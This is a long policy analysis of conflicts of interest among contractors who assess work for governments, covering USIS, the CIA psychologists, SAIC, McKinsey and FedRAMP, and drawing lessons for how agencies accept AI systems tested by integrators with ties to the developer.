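Shared ownership can tie an assessor to a company even if the company pays it nothing. Two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P to bonds from companies in which those two investors had important holdings. The difference was greater where the holdings were larger or had lasted longer, and better information at Moody's did not explain it. The equivalent in AI would be an integrator whose largest shareholder also owned part of the developer.

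These last two studies are the most useful to a government buyer because in both, the bias was linked to a connection outside the assessment itself. Neither gives a figure that applies to AI contracts. The companies in India and the United States chose and paid their rating agencies, and could drop one that displeased them. A developer generally cannot dismiss a government agency's integrator and can only withdraw other work from it, so the developer's influence should be weaker. On the other hand, an investor in India could often compare two ratings of the same company, whereas a government agency may have only one acceptance report and nothing as unambiguous as a default to show later that the report was wrong.

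None of the studies has a government client and an assessor that earns money from the vendor through other work. An agency could test this by giving the same model update to several integrators, some with income from the developer and some without, and having an outside laboratory rerun a random sample of their tests. The reruns would show whether the integrators with ties found more of the real faults or played them down.

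## Intelligence contractors who judged their own or their clients' work

US intelligence and security agencies have hired contractors for decades, and court filings, congressional inquiries and inspectors' reports describe some of the resulting conflicts of interest. These cases are closer to the AI case than the studies of auditors and rating agencies, because the contractors worked for governments. They still differ from it, because the contractors mostly judged their own work or a client's, whereas an integrator's tie is to an outside vendor.

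### Background checks at USIS

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, oversees about two million background checks a year for federal jobs and security clearances. In 1996 it turned its investigations office into a private company, USIS, which became the largest contractor for this work. USIS investigators interviewed applicants' friends and employers, checked court and credit records, and wrote reports. A USIS reviewer was supposed to check every report before the company sent the case to OPM.

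USIS also held a support contract, under which a separate team of its employees did final reviews on OPM's behalf and closed the cases. OPM's own staff reviewed certain types of cases, and the USIS team reviewed the rest. Those cases came from all of OPM's contractors, including USIS, so the company was sometimes the last to check its own work.

According to the Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014), USIS skipped the earlier check for one or more reports in at least 665,000 of the cases it sent OPM between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of the total. Employees used a program called Blue Zone to mark reports as reviewed in bulk, usually starting with the simplest ones. They called this dumping or flushing. The employee who did most of it wrote "Flushed everything like a dead goldfish" at the end of April 2010.

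The company had several financial reasons to do this even without the support contract. OPM paid it $95 to $2,500 per case. The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014) reports that 90% of the fee was due on delivery, and that at least 75% of senior executives' bonuses depended on earnings and revenue targets. OPM also rewarded the company's apparent speed with $11.7 million in performance bonuses for 2008 to 2010.

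The support contract seems to have mattered more for hiding the dumping. The Justice Department alleged that managers on the fieldwork side used information from the support contract to work out which types of case OPM's own staff were likely to review, and avoided dumping those. It quoted a June 2010 email in which an employee said the company had held back one type of case because of changes affecting the support team. In the integrator example's terms, the support contract lowered p, the chance of getting caught.

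The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the dumping. Merton Miller, who ran OPM's investigations service, told House staff in January 2014 that people on the support contract certainly had the opportunity to tip off their colleagues, but he had seen no investigative report identifying anyone who did. The Justice Department made its allegation two weeks later.

OPM nearly discovered the scheme on its own. In April 2011 it analysed one week of data and found that four USIS user accounts had released 13,113 reports, and that many reports marked as reviewed had never been opened. A USIS vice president blamed software problems, and the dumping continued for at least another 17 months, though it paused while OPM's auditors were on site.

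Blake Percival, a USIS director, gave the fuller account. He said the company fired him in June 2011 for refusing to dump cases. He sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. USIS employees made similar allegations in three other lawsuits, according to HuffPost (2013). USIS replied that it had "acted decisively to ensure the quality of our work".

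The complaint describes six of the dumped cases in detail. In all six, OPM did its own quality review and closed the case without noticing that USIS had skipped its own. A reviewer who sees only a finished report can't easily tell whether anyone reviewed it earlier, so the computer records were much more revealing. An agency that receives an AI test report has the same difficulty, and it could ask for the test logs as well.

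USIS and its parent company filed for bankruptcy in February 2015. They later settled by giving up at least $30 million that they said OPM owed them, and the Justice Department noted that liability had not been determined. The House Democrats, who had put the government's claim at more than $1 billion, blamed the conflict between the two contracts for undermining oversight, while the committee's Republican staff had focused on OPM's supervision of its contractors. Revenue targets probably caused the dumping, and both the conflict and weak supervision helped it continue. In February 2014 OPM gave all final reviews to federal employees.

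### The psychologists who assessed their own interrogations

In 2002 the CIA asked two contract psychologists, James Mitchell and Bruce Jessen, to help interrogate suspected members of al-Qaeda. They had worked at an Air Force school that prepares military personnel for capture and mistreatment. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) found that neither had conducted an interrogation before. They drew up a list of coercive techniques and used them on some of the CIA's most important prisoners. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, concluded that the CIA had tortured people.

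The psychologists also judged whether prisoners were mentally fit for more of this treatment, including some they were interrogating themselves, and they helped assess whether the programme worked. In 2005 they formed a company to do their work for the CIA. Its contract was worth more than $180 million with every option included, and the CIA had paid $81 million when it ended the contract in 2009. The CIA also agreed to cover the company's legal liability and paid more than $1 million under that agreement. A finding that the techniques did not work would have threatened the company's income.

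In its reply to the committee, the CIA (2013) conceded that it had "erred in permitting the contractors to assess the effectiveness of enhanced techniques", given their financial interest in further contracts. It had recognized part of this problem by 2003, when its headquarters ruled that no contractor could issue the official psychological assessment of a prisoner. But its contract with the company the psychologists formed two years later still required them to evaluate the techniques they had devised. The CIA said it had since taken steps to keep such clauses out of its contracts.

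The CIA disputed other findings. It argued that it had not outsourced the programme, since its own officers had closely managed the company's work. It also rejected the claim that the psychologists lacked relevant experience, pointing to their years at the Air Force school and to research on subjects such as captivity. It said their expertise was so unusual that it would have been "derelict" not to consult them. The argument for using an integrator that knows a developer's models well is similar. But even if the CIA needed the psychologists to design the programme, it did not necessarily need them to evaluate it.

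People outside the company also judged the programme favourably, so the conflict of interest does not fully explain the CIA's high opinion of it. Two senior CIA officers from outside the unit that ran the interrogations informally assessed the programme. They decided that testing the techniques properly would break federal rules on human experimentation. They then relied on briefings from the officers and contractors in charge, and called the programme a success without addressing whether the techniques worked.

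In 2005 the CIA asked two people it did not employ to review the programme. One admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the techniques and that his review depended heavily on what the programme's staff chose to give him. He nevertheless called the programme a "great success", but he was counting all the intelligence from detainees, whether or not coercion had produced it. The other concluded that there was "no objective way to answer the question of efficacy". The Senate Intelligence Committee found no indication in CIA records that any of the reviews had even checked whether the intelligence credited to the programme came from its prisoners.

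An outsider who must rely on staff for evidence may therefore judge the programme little better than a contractor who profits from the programme. The CIA's own medical officers also questioned whether the techniques were safe or effective, but managers regularly overrode such objections, and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. The contractors' income may have made their assessments more favourable, but the CIA had its own reasons to want good news, and it could have used the less favourable opinions it already had.

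### Booz Allen and the SWIFT data

Critics of the SWIFT audit documented the auditor's ties but did not show that the audit had failed. SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks about international payments. It handled about 12 million messages a day in 2006 and kept copies in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed large amounts of this data and searched it for signs of terrorist financing. SWIFT worried that officials might abuse this access, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton became the outside auditor, assigned to check the search records and verify that each search was appropriate.

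After the press revealed the programme in June 2006, European regulators asked the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) to document Booz Allen's conflicts of interest. The ACLU and Privacy International responded with *Booz Allen Not An Independent Check On SWIFT Surveillance* (2006). Booz Allen ranked ninth among federal information technology contractors that year, with $1.59 billion in such contracts. It employed about 1,000 former military and intelligence officers, including former heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). It had also worked on Total Information Awareness, a controversial Pentagon surveillance project, and one of its vice presidents had publicly urged companies to share more information with the government.

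The memo argues that a firm as dependent on the government as Booz Allen should not be the one checking the government's conduct, but it identifies no improper search that Booz Allen missed or covered up. The argument has some force, since any fee for this audit was probably small compared with the income that an awkward finding might have put at risk. But this only establishes a motive for leniency, and the reports that would show whether Booz Allen was lenient were not public.

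Accounts differ on who hired Booz Allen. The ACLU's *Belgians Confirm Illegality Of SWIFT Surveillance Program* (2006) reports that the US government enlisted the firm, but *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU member states' data protection authorities, lists the audit among SWIFT's own controls. If SWIFT was the client, Booz Allen was in much the same position as an AI integrator, hired by one party while earning far more from the party under review. If the government was the client, it had chosen its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

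The Working Party did not accept private audits, whoever carried them out, as a substitute for a public supervisor with full legal independence. It noted that SWIFT employees also reviewed the searches but, for security reasons, could not report the details to anyone else in the company. The central banks that oversaw SWIFT said data protection was outside their remit. According to The New York Times (2006), Peter Schaar, who chaired the Working Party, wanted an outside auditor from Europe.

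The Working Party also found that SWIFT had broken European data protection law by sending personal data to the United States without adequate safeguards and letting the Treasury take it in bulk, without telling the people concerned. An auditor could have correctly approved every individual search without coming across these violations. Booz Allen's ties aren't needed to explain this gap, because nobody had asked the firm whether the transfers were lawful.

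In November 2006, members of a civil liberties panel that the White House had appointed received a classified briefing on the programme. Several were impressed by the controls, according to a newspaper report that SWIFT reproduced in *"Scrupulous" attention to privacy of data*. They were considering abuses against Americans, which was not the Europeans' main concern. European auditors who examined a later version of the programme found nothing to audit because American officials had made requests orally, according to the blog emptywheel's *SWIFT*. This shows that a new auditor may find problems with the audit trail itself, but not that Booz Allen missed anything under the earlier arrangement.

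### Trailblazer

Trailblazer was an NSA programme to gather intelligence from the world's digital communications networks. It started in the 2000 fiscal year, relied largely on commercial technology and was due to begin working in 2009. In 2002 SAIC, a large defence contractor, won the main contract, initially worth about $280 million. The NSA's deputy director at the time had worked at SAIC before returning to the agency. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006.

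People who favoured ThinThread, a smaller system developed inside the NSA, believed the agency was wrong to choose Trailblazer instead. A complaint to the Pentagon's fraud hotline alleged that the NSA had wasted money on Trailblazer, disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs and modified or suppressed studies. The complaint led to an audit by the Department of Defense Inspector General, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The NSA rejected two of the audit's recommendations and accepted the others only in part. The agency's director replied that the world's most advanced experts in the field had examined the situation and were confident in the NSA's approach.

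The NSA had also received outside advice before it signed the contract with SAIC. In July 2001 the National Center for Applied Technology completed a study of the Trailblazer office, and that December it sent a follow-up at the request of the NSA's chief of signals intelligence programmes. The follow-up noted changes in management and contracting strategy that seemed likely to fix some of the problems the first study had identified. The government has blacked out the findings that come after this.

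Trailblazer is much weaker evidence about contractors' ties than the other cases. The allegations the government has released concern the NSA's own conduct and do not accuse a contractor of giving it biased advice. SAIC profited from a project that failed, and the deputy director's career is a reason for suspicion, but neither fact shows that the NSA misjudged Trailblazer because of SAIC. The agency may have preferred its own plan to the criticism it had received. Blaming the tie would require evidence of what SAIC told the NSA about its progress and how that differed from what SAIC's engineers knew.

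### How secrecy delayed discovery

Because the SWIFT programme was secret, European regulators could not review it until they learned of it from newspapers in the summer of 2006, more than four years after it began. Within about three months, Belgium's data protection authority found that SWIFT had broken the law.

The Senate committee's inquiry into the CIA was much slower. It grew out of an investigation, begun in December 2007, into the CIA's destruction of interrogation videotapes. From 2009 to 2012, a small group of staff read more than six million pages at a site the CIA leased. They could not interview the officers and contractors involved, because a criminal investigation was under way and the CIA would not compel anyone to appear. The committee approved the study in December 2012, and the executive summary became public two years later. By then, more than 12 years had passed since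 the CIA began using the psychologists' techniques, and the full study of more than 6,700 pages was still classified.

Many of the people interviewed for the Trailblazer audit asked the inspectors not to identify them because they feared reprisals from managers. A cover letter from the Department of Defense Inspector General shows that someone who requested the report in September 2013 received a heavily redacted copy in March 2016. The Inspector General's website still lists the full version as classified.

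Some of this delay would have occurred even without classified information. If the allegations are true, USIS's dumping was ordinary contract fraud, yet it lasted four and a half years. Percival's lawsuit stayed under court seal until October 2013, more than two years after he filed it. No unclassified programme closely matches the CIA's or the NSA's, so these cases can't be used to estimate how much time secrecy adds. They do show that classification adds delay by keeping out regulators and other outsiders who might recognise a problem, and by limiting what insiders can tell them.

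### What these cases cannot show

All four cases became public because somebody complained, sued or leaked. That rarely happens when a contractor assesses its own work honestly, or when it successfully conceals a bad assessment. The cases therefore cannot show how often conflicts like these lead to bad assessments, and the true rate could be higher or lower than a list of scandals suggests.

Estimating a rate would require knowing how many contractors do this kind of work, and the agencies have struggled to count their contract staff. In *Civilian Intelligence Community* (2014), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how eight civilian intelligence agencies reported these staff. In 37% of the 287 records it reviewed, the agencies lacked documents to support the number of people reported. In about a fifth of the records, they had misstated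 the contract's cost by more than 10%. They had also changed their definition of contract staff over time, which made it hard to compare years. Counting the contractors who assessed their own or a client's work would have required far more detail than counting all contract staff.

OPM may have been able to run a better test of whether the USIS support team favoured its own company. The team reviewed cases from all of OPM's contractors, including two other companies, CACI and KeyPoint, that did the same kind of fieldwork as USIS. OPM could have had federal staff review again a random sample of the cases the team had closed. The sample would have had to include cases that nobody had complained about. If the team had missed more faults in USIS's cases than in its competitors' cases of similar difficulty, that would have been good evidence of favouritism.

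## Contractors' conflicts in regulation and public purchasing

Civilian agencies keep fewer secrets than intelligence agencies, and courts and congressional committees have obtained some of their contractors' emails, drafts and staff lists. Two of these contractors, SAIC and the consulting firm McKinsey, each advised a regulator while working for companies with a stake in its decisions. They resemble an AI integrator more closely than USIS or the CIA's psychologists do, because their conflicts of interest came from being paid by other clients.

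### SAIC and the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian uses of nuclear material in the United States. In the 1990s it was considering a national standard for slightly radioactive scrap, which would have let companies recycle material without restriction if its contamination was below a set level. Congress and the public had opposed an earlier attempt. In 1992 the NRC hired SAIC, which later won the main Trailblazer contract, to do the technical analysis. SAIC estimated the radiation doses people would receive from recycled material and wrote a paper on the regulatory options. The NRC published the paper in 1999 and gave SAIC a second contract that year.

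Both contracts had strict terms on conflicts of interest, according to Judge Tatel's appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). SAIC promised to avoid work for others that might create a conflict, stated that it had no conflicts, and agreed to disclose any that came up. It repeated that statement each time the two sides changed the 1992 contract.

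At an open NRC meeting in October 1999, a member of the public accused SAIC of working for companies that created conflicts of interest. When the NRC asked, SAIC disclosed contracts with British Nuclear Fuels and Bechtel Jacobs, which were both helping the Department of Energy clean up a nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. SAIC was a subcontractor to British Nuclear Fuels, which planned to sell metal recycled from the site. For Bechtel Jacobs, SAIC estimated radiation doses and weighed the costs and benefits of recycling, much as it was doing for the NRC. The government later alleged that a SAIC employee had pasted text from an NRC report into one for Bechtel Jacobs.

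In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation*, Judge Roberts (2013) lists three more undisclosed ties that the government alleged. An SAIC vice president who worked on the 1999 contract had been an officer and board member of a trade association that campaigned for a national recycling standard. SAIC had pursued recycling work with Alaron, a company the NRC regulated. It was also developing a high-temperature process for treating radioactive waste, which the government said was meant to make much of the waste recyclable.

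The NRC ordered SAIC to stop work and ended the 1999 contract. The government then sued SAIC for breach of the 1992 contract and under the False Claims Act. In July 2008 a jury found that SAIC had knowingly submitted 60 false claims for payment and made 17 false statements. The jury awarded $78 for breach of contract and $1.97 million in False Claims Act damages, the full amount the NRC had paid on the claims. The judge tripled the False Claims Act damages, as the Act requires, and added $577,500 in penalties.

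The two awards differ so much because the judge gave different instructions for each. On the false claims, he told the jurors to ignore any value the NRC had received from SAIC's work. On the contract claim, he asked them what sum would put the NRC where it would have been if SAIC had kept its promises. The jurors may have thought the conflicts had done the NRC almost no financial harm, or they may have had no way to value impartiality in dollars.

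In December 2010 the appeals court upheld the verdict that SAIC had breached its contract, along with the $78 in damages. It also accepted the government's main argument about false claims. SAIC's invoices described its work accurately and did not mention conflicts, so the company argued that they could not be false unless the contract made payment depend on having no conflicts. Judge Tatel compared this to a supplier that promises 91-octane gasoline, knowingly delivers 87, and sends an invoice listing only the number of gallons. That invoice is a false claim if the promise was important to the government's decision to pay.

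The court nevertheless vacated the verdict on the false claims and sent them back for a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that they could combine what all of SAIC's employees knew and treat the total as the company's knowledge. Tatel wrote that this could turn a failure of communication into fraud, since it didn't require any one person to have known about both the other clients and the NRC's terms. The court also rejected the instruction to ignore the value of SAIC's work. The government could argue that the conflicts had made the advice worthless, but it would have to prove that.

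The ruling on knowledge matters for any large contractor. At an integrator, the sales team may know about a partnership with an AI developer, while someone in another office certifies that the firm has no conflicts. If neither knows what the other knows, the firm may have broken its contract without committing fraud. It can still be liable if it deliberately or recklessly avoided finding out. Two witnesses at SAIC's trial said that its system for catching conflicts left out some business relationships and described some projects incompletely. When the case returned to the trial court, Roberts found that a jury could consider whether one employee, a scientist, had actual knowledge, but found too little evidence for any others. The scientist testified that he had considered whether the Bechtel Jacobs project created a conflict and had decided that it did not.

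SAIC said it had honestly judged that there was no conflict, because the Oak Ridge work came under the Department of Energy, whose sites the NRC does not regulate. The government replied that the metal would fall under the NRC's rules once it left the site and went on sale. SAIC also defended the quality of its analysis. The NRC's project manager testified that the quality was "extremely high" and that the work was "the opposite of a conflict" because its methods were open and its results fairly conservative. The NRC continued to use the work after it learned of the ties.

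Other NRC staff thought the ties had done damage. Cheryl Trottier, who oversaw SAIC's work, testified that the public no longer trusted the analysis, so the NRC could not base its rule on it as planned. The NRC commissioned an independent peer review, but Trottier implied that only redoing the work could remove every trace of bias. An expert panel criticized the NRC's draft technical report on technical and conflict-of-interest grounds, according to NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. The Department of Energy also cancelled a recycling contract with SAIC, according to Public Citizen, another campaign group.

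The NRC dropped the rule in 2005. SAIC settled the false claims allegations in 2014, and the Justice Department's *Science Applications International Corporation Agrees to Pay $1.5 Million* notes that no court had found it liable. In more than ten years of litigation, the government did not establish that SAIC had understated any dose estimate to please a client. But even if the analysis was sound, the NRC could no longer use it for its main purpose. A regulator could lose the use of an AI safety test in the same way if the public later learned that the tester had been working for the developer.

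### McKinsey, the FDA and opioid makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States and monitors their safety. For more than a decade, McKinsey advised the FDA on running its offices while also advising makers of opioid painkillers on how to sell their drugs and deal with the agency. *The Firm and the FDA* (2022), an interim report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, counts 76 McKinsey contracts with the FDA between 2008 and 2022, worth more than $140 million, including $40 million from the centre that approves new drugs. McKinsey also carried out at least 75 projects between 2004 and 2019 for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its affiliates.

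At least 22 McKinsey consultants worked for both the FDA and opioid makers. McKinsey gave the committee lists of the staff on 37 FDA contracts, fewer than half the total. The committee also counted 37 FDA contracts with at least one consultant who was working for Purdue or had previously done so, so the overlap apparently extended to every contract it could check. The count does not distinguish consultants who had left a Purdue project years earlier from those still on one, and the contracts without staff lists may have been different.

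In 2011 at least four McKinsey consultants on a $1.8 million contract to improve the FDA's work on drug safety were also working for Purdue. One Purdue project involved writing scripts for a meeting with the FDA about the safety of OxyContin for children. In 2009 another consultant worked on a project that recommended Purdue defend itself against strict treatment under the FDA's opioid safety programme, or bring legal claims against the agency. Two years later McKinsey placed the same consultant in an FDA office that oversaw parts of that programme, on a project to define the office's role.

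McKinsey also used its government work to win private clients. In 2014 a partner told Purdue's chief executive that McKinsey had an "unequaled capability based on who we know and what we know", and mentioned its work for the FDA. Two years later a partner encouraged colleagues to talk to Purdue about Sentinel, the FDA's system for monitoring drugs already on the market. An AI integrator that had worked on an agency's testing programme could make a similar pitch to a developer.

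One FDA contract, which covered ten of the 37 engagements, required McKinsey to state that it had no organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose immediately any it discovered. The FDA told senators that it knew of no such disclosures and had learned of McKinsey's opioid clients from news reports in early 2021. McKinsey gave the committee no record of a disclosure either. Its internal policy limited disclosures to what was "absolutely necessary" but required it to report conflicts it could not avoid.

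In its *Statement on Report by the U.S. House Committee on Oversight and Reform* (2022), McKinsey described its FDA work as "administrative and operational". The firm said it had never advised the agency on regulatory decisions or particular drugs, and pointed out that its proposals often mentioned its experience in the pharmaceutical industry. NCMA, a professional association for contract managers, includes a longer extract in *McKinsey & Company’s Alleged Conflicts of Interest*, in which the firm says its opioid work was lawful but "fell short of the high standards we set for ourselves".

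This defence has some merit, because the committee's staff did not find that McKinsey had changed any FDA decision on an opioid. But a consultant who helps decide what a drug-safety office is responsible for can influence how closely it watches a client's product, even without mentioning the product. And the FDA could not have learned from a general reference to experience with drug companies that the person in its office was also working for Purdue.

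The clearest evidence that a client influenced McKinsey's advice comes from a memo that McKinsey wrote outside these contracts. In January 2018 it prepared the memo, six pages of suggestions, for Alex Azar, who was about to take over the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. A partner sent the sections on opioids and drug prices to colleagues who had served opioid makers and asked for comments. One of them warned that people who served those companies should not influence the opioid section.

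A senior partner who had led more than 30 Purdue projects, and was working on another at the time, commented anyway. He first told his colleagues that he served an opioid manufacturer. He wanted the memo to say that the crisis had many causes, including heroin, that most opioid prescriptions were for generic drugs, and that opioids had benefits for patients in severe pain. He also suggested that the department pay only for opioids in "abuse deterrent" forms, which are designed to be harder to misuse. McKinsey had been advising Purdue since 2014 on using such forms to drive generic competitors off the market, and estimated that this could bring in up to $400 million a year.

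Another senior partner, who worked with government clients, objected to many of the changes and pointed out that some policies would be "bad for Arnie's client", meaning Purdue. The final memo still contained the language about generics and the crisis's many causes. It no longer included a paragraph on the epidemic's damage, and it mentioned opioid manufacturers only once. The partner in charge told the Purdue adviser that she had not used all his suggestions but would keep the others in mind for "future live conversations".

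These drafts are unusually good evidence because they show who asked for each change and which client stood to benefit. But they don't show that every change was wrong, since heroin did kill many people and an adviser with no drug company clients might have said so too. The memo was also unsolicited policy advice, not a safety assessment, and the committee did not show that Azar acted on it.

In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to end federal criminal and civil investigations of its work for Purdue. Most of the case concerned its advice on selling more OxyContin, so the sum is a poor measure of harm to the FDA. The civil settlement also covered the government's allegation that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA about its conflicts, but it did not establish that the allegation was true. A former senior partner agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying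 records. The House committee had already found messages in which partners discussed keeping documents about Purdue on their laptops so they could delete them later.

### Contractors that ran the whole programme

SAIC and McKinsey gave advice that the agencies could in principle have ignored. In the early 2000s, the US Army and the Coast Guard gave contractors much more power. Each hired a "lead systems integrator" that worked out detailed requirements, chose subcontractors, managed their work and helped judge the results. An ordinary AI integrator has less power, but it takes on some of the same role when it writes both the test plan and the acceptance report for a system it built.

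The Army's Future Combat Systems programme was meant to produce a family of vehicles, drones and sensors linked by a single network. In 2002 the Army chose Boeing, working with SAIC, to run it. Army leaders believed they had too few staff with the right skills to manage so many connected projects, and that a large contractor could draw on the whole industry. They intended to supervise the contractor closely and make the final decisions themselves.

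When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the arrangement in 2007, it found that the Army and its contractor, Boeing, worked together almost as partners. This helped them solve problems quickly but made independent oversight harder, because the Army had taken part in many of the decisions it would later have to judge. The contract rewarded effort more than results, so Boeing could earn its full fee even if the finished system fell short. The Army had also planned to keep Boeing, as lead integrator, focused on development so that it would have no stake in what went into production, but later decided to give it early production work.

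GAO warned of a risk but did not find that Boeing or SAIC had given the Army false reports to protect their income. The Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems in 2009, but the program's ambitious technology and rising costs are enough to explain its failure without any dishonesty by the contractors.

The US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme was supposed to replace or modernize its ships, aircraft and communications. In 2002 the Coast Guard hired Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, to decide what mix of equipment to buy and then to supply it. The joint venture could give work to its own parent companies, and its staff led many of the teams that managed the projects.

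In 2004, GAO found that the Coast Guard still had not put effective oversight in place more than a year and a half after signing the contract. Despite documented problems with schedules, costs and performance, the Coast Guard had rated the contractor's first year at 87%, or "very good", and paid it $4 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus. GAO found little support for the calculations behind that score.

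One early project lengthened old patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. The first boat's hull buckled within months of delivery, and in November 2006 the Coast Guard took all eight converted boats out of service. Michael DeKort, a Lockheed Martin engineer, had complained about the boats' electronics within the company, then to the government, and then in a published video. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General confirmed part of his account. Some cables and outdoor equipment did not meet the contract's requirements, and the Coast Guard had relied heavily on the contractor's own certification. Lockheed Martin maintained that it had kept the Coast Guard informed and met its obligations.

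In a separate lawsuit over the hulls, the Justice Department alleged that Bollinger Shipyards, the subcontractor that converted the boats, had given the Coast Guard a figure for hull strength about twice the true one. Bollinger said this was an engineering mistake and settled in 2015 for $8.5 million, without a finding of liability. Whether it was a mistake or a lie, the Coast Guard needed someone of its own to check the calculation before the work began.

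The Inspector General reported in 2007 that Coast Guard engineers had warned, before construction started, that the structure of a new class of large cutters might not last the intended 30 years. Managers went ahead anyway, partly because the engineers had only an advisory role in the programme. CIA managers similarly overrode the doubts of the agency's medical officers. In April 2007 the head of the Coast Guard, Admiral Thad Allen, said that it had relied too much on contractors to do the government's work, and the Coast Guard began to take over the lead integrator's role.

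Congress had reached a similar conclusion. In the defence authorization act for 2007, it barred lead systems integrators from having a direct financial interest in the individual systems they managed, with some exceptions. The next year's act largely prohibited the Pentagon from awarding new lead systems integrator contracts after October 2010 and told it to build up its own workforce. In 2010, Congress also restricted the Coast Guard's use of these contracts. Rebuilding the workforce was harder than banning the contracts, because an agency that has spent years without its own engineers needs years to train or hire new ones.

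### FedRAMP's paid assessors

Many federal agencies now get AI services, including Claude, through FedRAMP, the cloud approval programme. To get a product approved, a cloud company describes how it meets the government's security requirements, then hires an accredited outside firm to test the product and write a report. For most products so far, an agency that wanted the product has reviewed the description and the report and decided whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff then check the same documents, and other agencies can rely on the approval instead of starting again.

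Reusing one assessment across agencies saves much repeated work, but many agencies may then rely on a weak assessment. The company under review chooses and pays the assessor, as factories in Gujarat once did. Two important safeguards are that FedRAMP's staff examine the assessor's work and that an assessor can lose its accreditation for poor work.

In early 2026 the investigative news organization ProPublica described how these safeguards worked for GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. It drew on internal FedRAMP records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The Justice Department had adopted GCC High by early 2020, after an outside assessment and its own review. FedRAMP's staff began their review that April. They asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers, and agreed to start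 with just the email service. According to the reviewers, Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, but Microsoft never did, even for email.

Microsoft's assessors had apparently struggled too. FedRAMP knew that assessment firms might hesitate to criticize the companies that paid them, so it encouraged the firms to share their doubts in confidence. A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos did so in 2020. Both admitted that it was, in the reviewer's words, "difficult to impossible" to get what they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment.

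If the reviewer is right, the assessors' official work left out a doubt they expressed in private. That would be close to direct evidence that their tie to the vendor had softened their report, and an agency reading only the official package would have missed the warning. But the account comes from one unnamed person. Kratos said it "absolutely refutes" that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft had supplied every required diagram. It also denied that its talks with FedRAMP were a back channel. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it knew of no such back channel.

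GSA, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that paying assessors in this way is not an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It said assessors should put any concerns in the formal findings, where the cloud company can respond. The rule is reasonable, but FedRAMP's invitation to speak privately suggests that its staff did not expect assessors to follow it. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should push Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some assessors more training.

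FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions, and told Microsoft to start again if it still wanted approval. At a meeting that December, Microsoft's representative argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the assessor and the Justice Department. Melinda Rogers, the department's chief information officer, backed him. She had approved GCC High herself, and her department already depended on it. She joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company said there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and the approval.

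A new FedRAMP team reopened the review in 2024. It reviewed only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence" in judging the system's overall security. FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Its staff had concluded that refusal would disrupt the agencies already using the product. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams, and that the company never received the team's critical findings.

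The assessors' pay explains only part of this. FedRAMP's reviewers did not work for Microsoft, and they could not get the diagrams either. The deciding factor was that agencies could use the product during the review, which made it harder to refuse each year. An assessor paid by the government would have had less reason to leave its doubts out of a report, but it might well have faced the same missing documents and pressure to approve. An AI model that thousands of officials use during its trial period could become just as hard to reject.

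In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers based in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems and had not told the department. Microsoft had the same arrangement for GCC High, although the Justice Department restricted such work to US citizens unless it granted a waiver. The written security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020, but an official told ProPublica that the department learned of the arrangement from the news. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems.

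A vendor can also mislead an honest assessor. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee. It accuses her of hiding a cloud platform's weaknesses from outside assessors and telling colleagues to conceal them during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture, which the department has not charged, said it had reported the matter to the government itself. Changing who pays the assessor would not prevent such deception, though unannounced tests might.

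FedRAMP is now less able to catch what assessors miss. By early 2026 the Trump administration had cut FedRAMP's staff to about two dozen and its budget to $10 million, while the programme was approving products at a record pace. GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. But many agencies lack the staff to make that decision, so they depend on the vendor and the assessor it pays. Even a careful FedRAMP review leaves out much of AI safety, because it examines how a cloud service protects data, not how often the model gives false or dangerous answers.

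### Sorting the cases

McKinsey's memo to Azar is the only case in which documents show that someone with a conflicting client changed the advice a government received. The GCC High case may be similar, but that depends on a disputed account of what the assessors said in private. Neither case has been shown to involve a contractor hiding a fault in a system it had tested.

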